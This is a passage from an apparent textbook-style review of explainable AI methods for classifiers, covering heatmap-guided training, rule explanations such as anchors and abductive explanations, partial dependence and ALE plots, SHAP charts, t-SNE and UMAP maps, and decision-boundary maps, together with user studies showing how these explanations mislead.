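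If a heatmap shows that a network relies on a shortcut, an obvious remedy is to train the network until the heatmap looks right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether such training changes what the network does. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a background that went with the label, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images and was random in the decisive test.

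Training minimised the usual classification error plus λ times an extra term, where λ sets the strength of the guidance. The researchers compared four such terms:

| Extra term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the garment is visible |
| Uncertainty | No preference for any class when the garment is hidden |
| Invariance | Little attribution outside the garment |
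| Alignment | A heatmap that matches the garment's shape |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the images given to the network, while invariance and alignment act on its gradient map. Invariance and alignment made the maps more plausible, raising the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in plausibility. These accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried five values of λ and reported the one that did best on the same test.

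Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks' behaviour directly by showing them only the garment or only the shortcut. After training with sufficiency, the networks relied more on the garment when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly predictive background. The tint was harder to remove because it also covers the garment. Invariance and alignment had weaker and less consistent effects.

Gradient-based heatmaps, which the training had targeted, improved most in appearance, while those from occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less. An engineer who has trained a network on its gradient maps should therefore check it with a different kind of explanation or, better, test it on images without the shortcut.

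Faithfulness didn't reliably improve either. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by replacing pixels with an average colour, once starting from the most important and once from the least, and recording when the predicted class changed. With the patch at 95 percent, a combination of all four terms made the network more accurate without the shortcut, increased its reliance on the garment and moved the heatmaps towards the garment, but the heatmaps' faithfulness scores fell. The researchers suggest that the heatmaps had moved further than the network's behaviour, which still depended partly on the patch. The untreated network's heatmaps had highlighted the patch, which looked wrong but accurately showed what that network used.

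## Rules as explanations and how far they match the model

Rules are easier to test than heatmaps, which are hard to prove wrong because they make no definite prediction about the next photograph. Anyone who can run a loan classifier can check the rule "if the credit score is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan" by looking for an applicant with a score in that range whom the model approves. The same check works for both surrogate trees, which imitate the whole model, and anchors, which explain single predictions.

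### Rules for the whole model

To build a surrogate tree, an engineer runs the classifier on many inputs and fits the tree to the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. Suppose the tree and the model agree on 950 of 1,000 loan applicants, a fidelity of 95 percent. If 60 of the applicants are students, the tree may agree with the model on only 20 of them. Fidelity is then 33 percent for students and 99 percent (930 of 940) for everyone else. If the model can only approve or refuse, reversing the tree's predictions for students would match the model more often, on 40 of the 60. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, so an engineer should also calculate fidelity for each group that matters.

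Even when fidelity is perfect, the rules may use different features from the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, give an example with two features that are always equal in the data. The model outputs "yes" if the second feature is at least zero, and the rule outputs "yes" if the first one is. Their outputs match on every case in the data, although the rule leaves out the only feature that the model uses. They would differ on an input with 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, but the data contain no such input.

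### How the anchor search works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, argue that a simple surrogate cannot fully capture a complex model and that users can't tell where the surrogate goes wrong. They propose explaining each prediction with a short rule, called an anchor. For example, a model that rates film reviews labelled the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was the presence of both "not" and "bad". When a program kept these two words and replaced others with similar words, the model almost always still predicted "positive".

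Two numbers describe an anchor:

precision = share of the altered inputs meeting the rule that keep the original label

coverage = share of all altered inputs that meet the rule

If 100 of 1,000 altered inputs meet a rule and 96 of those keep the label, precision is 96 percent and coverage is 10 percent. A rule that lists every feature of the input has perfect precision but applies to almost nothing else. The search therefore looks for the widest coverage among rules with a precision of at least 95 percent:

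1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition that the original input meets, such as "never married".
3. For each candidate, generate altered inputs that meet it and run the model on them. Spend most of the runs on candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision. Accept one as an anchor if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 95 percent.
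5. Add another condition to each of the ten and repeat, dropping any rule that covers less than the best anchor so far.
6. When no candidates remain, return the anchor with the widest coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on tables of data about income, reoffending and loans, with three types of model for each. When an anchor applied to a new row, its prediction matched the model's 93 to nearly 100 percent of the time. But the average anchor applied to only 1 to 29 percent of rows, so a user needs several to understand the whole model. For one model of reoffending, ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the rows.

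Anchors can expose a model's faults. One anchor for predicting a new arrest included the conditions "male" and "black", which Ribeiro and colleagues took as a sign that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. In a system that answers questions about photographs, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when the researchers asked what floor was in the picture.

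Anchors are less useful for close decisions. A model gave one man a 57 percent probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of his twelve features. An anchor that long shows little except that almost any change could alter the answer. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, notes that a program must first divide features such as age into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

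### Rules that hold for every possible input

An anchor's precision is an estimate from samples, so it depends on which altered inputs the program generates. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, proposed computing explanations by logical reasoning instead. Let v be the input and c its predicted class. A set of features X is an abductive explanation if

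for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, the model assigns x to class c

and if this would no longer be true after removing any feature from X.

To find such a set, a program starts with all the feature values and tries dropping them one at a time. At each step it uses a solver, software that either finds an input meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exists. If the solver proves that no input with the remaining values gets a different class, the program drops the feature permanently.

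*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) illustrates this with a tiny model that classifies animals. The model scores each class using one feature and picks the class with the highest score.

| Class | Feature | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
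| Bug | Six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venom | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

For a bear, the complete explanation is "gives milk". That feature gives "mammal" a score of 0.3615, which no other class can reach.

For a pit viper, the anchor-search program Anchor returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins: reptile". A toad also meets these four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, with a score of 0.0079, because it has no tail. The model doesn't use hair or teeth at all. The exact explanation is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". With these values fixed, "reptile" scores at least −0.0445 and every other class scores −0.0537 or less, so the model predicts "reptile" whether or not the animal is venomous, although venom is the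 only feature in the reptile score.

### How often sampled rules fail

Ignatiev and colleagues then tested Anchor and LIME on larger models, with 50 trees per class, trained on five tabular datasets. They treated the features that LIME selected as a rule. For every distinct row, a solver searched for an input that met the rule but got a different prediction. The table shows how often the solver found such an input, and the average number of conditions in Anchor's rules and in the exact rules.

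| Data | Anchor's rules that fail | LIME's rules that fail | Conditions, Anchor | Conditions, exact | Features in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 12 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 15 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 21 |

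Anchor's rules are short partly because they leave out conditions that the prediction depends on. The loan data are an exception, since one or two features are usually enough to determine the model's prediction.

Exact rules also take longer to compute when there are many features. Anchor needed 0.1 to 0.4 seconds per prediction. Repairing one of its rules took less than half a second on four of the tables but more than 8 seconds on the German credit data, and finding the shortest correct rule for that data took about a minute. The solver also needs the model written out as logical conditions, while Anchor only needs to run it. Speed has since become less of an obstacle for some models, and *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) mentions two exact approaches that are faster than Anchor.

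The failure rates look worse than they are, because a single counterexample makes a rule fail, even if it describes a person who doesn't exist. Anchor requires a precision of only 95 percent, so a rule can meet that requirement and still fail this test. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test by citing Ribeiro and colleagues' description of an anchor, under which changes to the other features "do not matter". That is a fair criticism of their description, but their formal definition allows exceptions.

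Measuring precision directly is a fairer test of Anchor. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this for small neural networks in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, using a program that estimates how many possible inputs meet a rule and how many of those get the predicted class. Anchor's own estimates of precision averaged about 0.99. The measured precision was lower by 0.13 on the loan data, 0.25 on the reoffending data and 0.34 on the income data. On the income data, then, rules that Anchor estimated would hold 99 percent of the time held on average for about 65 percent of the possible inputs that met them. When they counted only inputs that matched the original on at least half of the features not in the rule, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

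Part of the gap arises because the first test counted every combination of features equally, including ones that hardly ever occur, while Anchor samples from real data. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses background knowledge to exclude impossible combinations. On most datasets, it then found more than 80 percent of SHAP's explanations correct, more than 60 percent of Anchor's and more than 40 percent of LIME's. Most of the correct explanations contained unnecessary conditions. Sampled rules are therefore more reliable on realistic inputs than the first test suggested, but a user still can't assume that a particular rule is right.

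Attributions can also rank features differently from exact explanations. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared the two on network traffic data and found average rank correlations of only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. This doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong, because one prediction can have several exact explanations. If a bank's model approves anyone with a high income or high savings, an applicant with both has two exact explanations, "high income" and "high savings", because either one is enough for approval without the other.

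### Sufficient and necessary parts of a photograph

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, apply sufficiency and necessity to photographs. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label when all other pixels are masked. It is necessary if masking the set changes the label. They call a set complete if it is both, and in each case they look for a set from which no pixel can be removed without losing the property.

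They prove that a set of pixels is an abductive explanation exactly when it is sufficient whatever values the other pixels take. But their program, ReX, masks the other pixels only by setting them to zero. It also approximates the answer, because an exact search would take too long. It ranks the pixels by estimated influence and adds them in that order until the set meets the conditions. This takes about 6 seconds per photograph on a ResNet50.

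One of their examples shows how much weaker this is than a logical guarantee. The classifier labelled a photograph of a ladybug "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels was enough to produce the same label. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph to that set changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

A sufficient set may also support the label only weakly. For one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier's confidence was 0.60 on the whole image but 0.04 on the sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler therefore also looked for complete sets that gave the original confidence. Across three classifiers and three collections of photographs, sufficient sets covered about 4 percent of the image on average, and these complete sets about 53 percent. A viewer who sees only the sufficient set could easily conclude that the classifier ignores the rest of the photograph.

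Masking a complete set shows what distinguishes the label from its nearest alternative. When Kelly and Chockler masked the set for a colobus monkey, including the muzzle, the classifier changed its label to "guenon", another monkey. The rest of the image was still enough for the classifier to label the animal as a monkey.

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, offer a statistical guarantee instead. Their method turns any heatmap into a region that should preserve the label, at a confidence level that the user chooses:

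1. Take a set of calibration photographs and compute a heatmap for each.
2. For each photograph, find the highest attribution threshold at which the pixels above it still produce the original label. Set the other pixels to the average colour.
3. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95 percent of the photographs.
4. In a new photograph, keep everything above the common threshold.

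The size of the region then shows how informative the heatmap is, because a region that includes nearly the whole photograph will usually preserve the label but explain very little. In most of Alkhatib and Lowry's tests, FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values quickly, gave the smallest regions. When they kept or removed whole superpixels, FastSHAP's regions covered 24 percent of the image on average for ten kinds of animals, but 95 percent for 102 kinds of flowers. The regions from KernelSHAP, an older approximation, covered at least 94 percent on all six datasets.

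The regions also preserved the label less often than a user might expect from a 95 percent guarantee. With FastSHAP and superpixels, the rate was 92.7 percent for flowers and 90.5 percent for pets. With individual pixels, it fell to 84.8 percent on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The ladybug example suggests this may be because the proof limits the chance that the threshold is too high and excludes pixels that the label needs, but not the chance that a lower threshold lets in extra pixels that change the label. The guarantee is also an average over photographs, so the rate for one kind of photograph may be much lower, as with the surrogate tree and the students.

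### How people use rules

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's answers. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's answers for ten new cases and could choose "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of cases they answered and the percentage of those answers that were right.

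| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| One from LIME | 89.2 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 98.1 |
| One anchor | 43.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 97.8 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Two anchors | 62.3 | 87.4 | 45.4 | 95.8 |

People with anchors were usually right when they answered, and they answered faster. On the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction after one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. But they also answered far fewer cases. Multiplying the share of cases they answered by the share of those answers that were right shows that after one anchor, they correctly predicted about 43 percent of all the income cases, no more than without any explanation. After one LIME explanation, people got 61 percent right and 28 percent wrong, while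 those with an anchor made no mistakes. So people mainly learned from anchors when not to guess, which is valuable if mistakes do serious harm but is different from understanding more of the model.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of explanation for a system that advises people with diabetes on managing their condition. The explanations were either rules or examples of past situations in which the advice had turned out right or wrong. The researchers expected rules to help more, because a rule shows where the system's advice changes. People who saw rules were better at naming the factor that had decided a particular piece of advice, but neither rules nor examples taught people to predict what the system would advise. Knowing the deciding factor in one situation may not help much in the next, where the factor may be different.

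Rules can also mislead people who read them carefully. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 41 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, whether they would trust a model enough to use it for such decisions. The model used race and gender, the features that students had said it should most clearly leave out. Each participant saw either the model or one of three sets of rules, all of which agreed with the model on more than 97 percent of test cases.

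| What participants saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules that included race and gender | 10% |
| Rules without race and gender | 70% |
| Rules without race and gender, but with earlier jail terms and missed court dates | 88% |

With only about ten people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the first two groups and the last two is very large. Participants' comments confirmed that they had mainly looked for race and gender, which would have been sensible if the rules had listed the features the model used. A warning that the rules showed only correlations didn't prevent this mistake, and it couldn't be detected from the rules' high fidelity. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races,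 only one of the six trusted it.

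## Plots of a model's overall behaviour

A short rule shows where a model's answer changes, but not by how much. To see the amount, engineers plot the output against one feature. The best-known chart of this kind is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman described in 2001. Let u be the feature of interest and vᵢ the values of all the other features in row i of a table with n rows:

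PD(u) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(u, vᵢ)

To draw it, a program sets u to the same value in every row, runs the model on all rows and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for the next value of u. For a loan model, the curve might show the average predicted chance of approval if every applicant had a credit score of 600, then 610, and so on.

### Effects that cancel out

Take the model f(u, v) = uv, where v is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half. At u = 3 the outputs are 3 and −3, which average zero, and the same happens at every other value:

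PD(u) = ½ × u + ½ × (−u) = 0

The curve is flat even though raising u by 1 raises the prediction by 1 in half of the rows and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Most readers would conclude from the curve that the model ignores u. If u were the dose of a drug, the model might predict that a higher dose helps half of the patients and harms the rest, but the chart would make the dose look irrelevant.

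The remedy is to draw one curve per row, called an individual conditional expectation curve. For uv, one curve rises and the other falls, forming a cross. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) counts it as a considerable advantage that effects can no longer cancel out. The individual curves require no extra computing, because the partial dependence curve is their average. But the chart becomes overcrowded when there are many rows, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) notes.

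### Combinations that never occur

Partial dependence also combines every value of u with every row, whether or not the combination makes sense. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, gives the example of height and weight. To compute the curve at 1.80 metres, the program gives everyone that height, including people who weigh 10 kilograms. The training data contained no such person, so the model's output may be erratic, as with the blacked-out photographs in deletion tests. Suppose half of the people in the data are small children, and the model predicts a risk of 0.2 for adults at 1.80 metres and 0.9 for the children when they are given that height. The curve then shows the average, 0.55, although the prediction for real people of that height is 0.2.

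This weakness also makes manipulation possible. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) covers adversarial attacks on partial dependence plots. In principle, a company could change its model's outputs only for impossible combinations of applicant characteristics. This would change the curve without changing the decision for any real applicant. Individual curves don't prevent this, because they include the same impossible combinations.

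A marginal plot avoids them by averaging only over rows that really have the value in question, such as people of about 1.80 metres. But tall people are also heavier, so the curve mixes the effect of height with that of weight. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots separate the two:

1. Divide the feature's range into short intervals, such as 1.75 to 1.80 metres.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model with the height set to the lower end and again with it set to the upper end. Leave everything else unchanged and take the difference.
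3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

For very short intervals, this becomes

ALE(u) = ∫ E[∂f/∂u given u = z] dz − constant

where E stands for the average over rows in which u has the value z. Weight stays fixed within each comparison, so its own effect drops out, and nobody's height changes by more than five centimetres. The table compares the three charts for data in which u and v are almost equal in every row and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each entry describes the curve for u.

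| Model | Partial dependence | Marginal plot | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | Flat | Rises | Flat |
| u − v | Rises | Flat | Rises |
| uv | Flat | U-shaped | U-shaped, half as deep |

In the first row, the marginal plot makes a feature that the model ignores look important, and in the second it hides one that the model uses. In the third, partial dependence is flat because it includes combinations such as u = 1 with v = −1. The real outputs are close to u², and ALE assigns half of this variation to each feature. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* warns that ALE curves are hard to interpret when features are strongly correlated, and recommends plotting the features together. That warning applies here because u never changes without v in these data.

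Wilming and colleagues consider marginal plots suitable for a different purpose, finding features that are associated with the label. In the earlier example of a model that computes x₁ − x₂ to remove noise, the marginal plot and the partial dependence curve for x₂ differ, but both are correct. The marginal plot is flat because x₂ on its own carries no information about the label, while the partial dependence curve falls because the model subtracts x₂.

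Effects can still cancel out in ALE. If v is +1 or −1 equally often at every value of u, the differences in each interval average to zero, and the ALE curve for uv is as flat as the partial dependence curve. An engineer who suspects both problems therefore needs individual curves as well as ALE.

### SHAP summary plots and additive models

SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gives every feature an attribution for every row. A summary plot combines these over many rows, for example by drawing a bar for each feature's average absolute attribution. A dependence plot shows a single feature, with a dot for each row, the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis.

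Suppose a model outputs uv, where u and v are independent features that each average zero. The attribution of u is then uv/2. Setting only one feature to its value leaves the average output at zero, so the feature set second is credited with all of uv, and each feature comes second in half of the orders. The summary plot therefore shows a clear bar for u, although the partial dependence curve for u is flat. The dependence plot shows a cross. A reader who sees only the bar can't tell whether raising u raises or lowers the output.

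Short bars can mislead too. If a table contains the same information in two columns, such as education in words and in years, the columns may share the importance, so that each looks less important than education is.

Generalized additive models (GAMs) need no separate explanation. Their output is a sum of functions of one feature each:

f(x) = constant + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

The chart for a feature plots its function g, so it is faithful by construction. If people draw wrong conclusions from it, the cause must be something other than unfaithfulness, such as how they read it.

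### How data scientists read the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether such charts help data scientists find faults. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work, then built these problems into 1994 US census data, which models use to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For instance, they replaced the age of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The trained model's predictions then jumped at age 38.

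Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model. Six had a GAM with its charts, and five had SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees. The researchers asked a question about each problem and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a current model | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
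| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| Education included twice | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

The two problems that most people noticed don't require reading a chart closely. Participants noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 attempts, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant looked at the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant was using a GAM, so the chart showed the model exactly. The jump was a sign of faulty data, but the participant thought it reflected how income really varies with age.

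Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not less confident in the explanations. They did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use, or how often people voiced suspicion. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready. One person who saw false SHAP charts explained them with a story about an educated, married, white employee with a high income, and said this "makes actual sense".

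People who used the GAM answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. The comparison is imperfect because the two tools explained different models, though these were about equally accurate. Hardly anyone in either group could explain what the numbers on the charts meant. The table shows the percentage of participants who described the score axis in each way.

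| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 54.6 |
| One feature | 1.9 | 7.5 | 43.0 | 47.6 |
| All features | 1.9 | 1.9 | 48.2 | 48.0 |

Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. A quiz about reading charts doesn't reveal this misunderstanding, because someone who has it can still correctly read off the third most important feature.

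More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, though that correlation was weak (−0.27). The survey participants couldn't explore the data, which may have made faults harder to find, but the eleven data scientists who could explore it also missed most of them.

### Maps of a network's internal representation

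Charts of single features are of little use for photographs, so engineers often take the numbers that a late layer of the network computes, perhaps 500 per image, and use a program to place each image as a dot on a plane. Separate clusters of cat and dog dots are not enough to show that the network distinguishes the two firmly, though people may read the plot that way.

The two most popular programs for such maps are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018. t-SNE works as follows.

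1. For each point i, convert the distances d to all other points into probabilities that say how likely each is to be its neighbour:

   P(j given i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

2. Choose σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. Calculate similar probabilities for the dots on the plane, and move the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

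Because of step 2, the size of an island means little. A dense cluster gets a small σ and a loose one a large σ, so both can end up equally wide on the map. Distances between islands are also unreliable, because the probability for two points is close to zero whether they are far apart or extremely far apart.

Even a wide gap may be an artefact. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding the same constant C to all squared distances leaves the map unchanged. The addition multiplies every exponential for point i by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels in the fraction. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within each of two clusters and 4 between them, and we add 100 to both. The silhouette score in the table is (b − a)/b, where a is the average distance within a cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster.

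| Data | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Altered | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 |

t-SNE can draw exactly the same map for data with clearly separate clusters and for altered data in which a point is only about 1.5 percent further from the other cluster than from its own. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset has such an impostor, with clusters as weakly separated as one likes. They built one for measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was hard to tell from the map of the real data. The order of each point's neighbours was the same in both datasets, so the map still contained some correct information.

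They also prove that any map t-SNE can produce may come from data in which all distances are almost equal. Many datasets with hundreds of dimensions are close to that state. In such data, a single point can greatly change the map. When the researchers generated 400 points with 2,000 dimensions, in two groups, t-SNE showed two clusters. After they added one point in the middle, the clusters disappeared because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most others.

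Very unusual points, by contrast, can end up among the ordinary ones on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues prove that when there are many points, no finished t-SNE map can separate one dot from the others by more than about 3.3 times the width of the others (or 3.3 units, if the others span less than one unit). In practice the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. In data on 5,050 credit card users, 50 of whom were committing fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the honest ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most, kept them mostly apart.

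In the same team's experiments, UMAP also produced similar maps for the real cells and the impostor, though it was less sensitive to a single added point. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises that insights from UMAP "should never be take[n] at face value" and need experimental validation.

A better program can't fully solve the problem, because a plane has too little room. Suppose an image has 100 neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. On a plane, at most five dots can lie within a given distance of a central dot while staying farther than that from one another, so a map must misplace most of the 100. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that for most possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of points. They conclude that two- and three-dimensional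 maps must misrepresent some neighbourhoods. But the growth can be slow. For 10,000 points with ten neighbours each, their general formula gives a minimum of only about 1.5 dimensions, so it doesn't by itself rule out a correct flat map of that size.

### Misuse and defence of these maps

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that t-SNE recovers clusters if they are well separated in the data, so islands on a t-SNE map can reflect real clusters. However, clear islands do not imply that the data are strongly separated.

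In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis to find out how often researchers make such mistakes. Of these papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Based on earlier experiments, Jeon and colleagues judged the two methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes. The papers often used them for such comparisons anyway, and 44 percent gave no reason for their choice of method. Several of the 12 researchers interviewed for the study, all of whom use such maps, regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Published guides to using the methods properly had not ended the misuse.

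An engineer who judges a classifier by the gap between cats and dogs is comparing the separation of classes. The fraud example casts doubt on the advice about outliers. That advice rests partly on an experiment in which people found outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but the result may not hold for data in which t-SNE places the outliers inside a cluster. An engineer looking for unusual inputs should measure distances in the original numbers.

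Scientists in other fields also misread dimensionality reduction maps. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misinterpretations were common. Researchers often used a map first to confirm what they already knew and then to form new hypotheses. Seeing the expected groups in a map can therefore lead them to trust other patterns in it that nobody has checked.

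Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, see little use for t-SNE and UMAP maps, even in exploring data. They wrote a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances and spread, the elephant scored as well as t-SNE and UMAP or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, confirmed these results but objected that both measures leave out what biologists want to see, which is which cells belong together. On three datasets, a cell's neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps predicted its type with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with less than 62 percent for PCA and the elephant. The cell types came from a clustering program, which might have favoured maps with clusters, but a simulation with known types gave the same result.

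The exact neighbours were much less reliable. Of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map, on average between 1.5 and 4 were also among its ten nearest in the original data. Lause and colleagues therefore recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, but not to measure anything, and want every finding checked in the original data. This compromise is reasonable for classifiers too. If a few photographs labelled "dog" sit among the cats, they are worth looking at, but the width of the gap between the clusters is no evidence of how well the network will do on new photographs.

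### Maps of the decision boundary

A map of dots doesn't show what the classifier would answer in the spaces between them. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, fill these in:

1. Place the images on a plane with a modified version of UMAP.
2. Lay a fine grid over the plane and create an artificial input for every grid point. Each is a weighted average of reference images, in which those nearby on the plane count most.
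3. Run the classifier on these inputs.
4. Colour each grid point by the predicted label and the classifier's certainty.

The coloured areas show predictions for blended images, not real photographs, though they look like territories with borders. The plane is also only a thin slice of all possible images. An image plotted deep inside the "dog" area may be classified as "airliner" after a change too small to see, if that change moves it off the plane.

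DeepView's maps have tidy territories partly because of how the method measures distance. It adds up how much the image and the classifier's predicted probabilities change along the straight line from one image to another, so images with the same prediction end up closer together. A clean border shows that the classifier gives different labels on its two sides, but those labels may be wrong. Schulz and colleagues propose checking the map by recreating each known image from its position on the plane and testing whether the classifier still gives it the original label.

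Decision maps can correct mistakes that dots alone would cause. *ShapDBM* (2026) draws such maps from Shapley values. For a classifier of digit images, the coloured map showed areas that were far less simple than the dots suggested. The area for the digit 1 had looked compact partly because some dots covered others. The digit 3 had three separate zones, for light, grey and dark digits, but the dots showed only two. This helped the researchers identify which images needed preprocessing.

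### Does a map help people decide which model to trust?

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested a later version of DeepView that shows how uncertain a classifier is. They asked 196 people, recruited online, to imagine choosing a system to recognise handwritten digits for a company. All of them first compared two classifiers by accuracy alone. The first classifier had 99 percent accuracy in training and 80 percent on new examples, and the second had 95 and 90 percent. On average, people trusted the second more, rating it 2.37 and the first 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 6, where lower numbers mean more trust.

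A group of 100 then used the maps to compare two further classifiers with equal accuracy. Dark blue marked certain predictions and light blue marked uncertain ones. One classifier had few uncertain points, and these were badly written digits. The other had many, and its uncertain examples made less sense. The ratings were 2.91 and 3.51. Newen and colleagues concluded that the map supports trust calibration, meaning that people trust a system as much as it deserves.

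That conclusion is too strong. The instructions told participants that a darker map meant a more certain classifier, so they could prefer the first one simply by following the legend. A classifier that is confidently wrong would also produce a dark map, and the experiment didn't include one. Of the 85 people who answered a question about what decided their rating, 36 named the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 named the individual examples, which were the only way they had to judge whether the uncertainty made sense.

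People who saw the maps were no more satisfied with the explanation, and trusted it no more, than the 96 who saw only percentages. They agreed slightly more with statements of mistrust, such as that the explanation was misleading. Newen and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above their own threshold of 0.05. Several participants found the coloured background the most confusing part.

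## Whether heatmaps let people predict what a model will do

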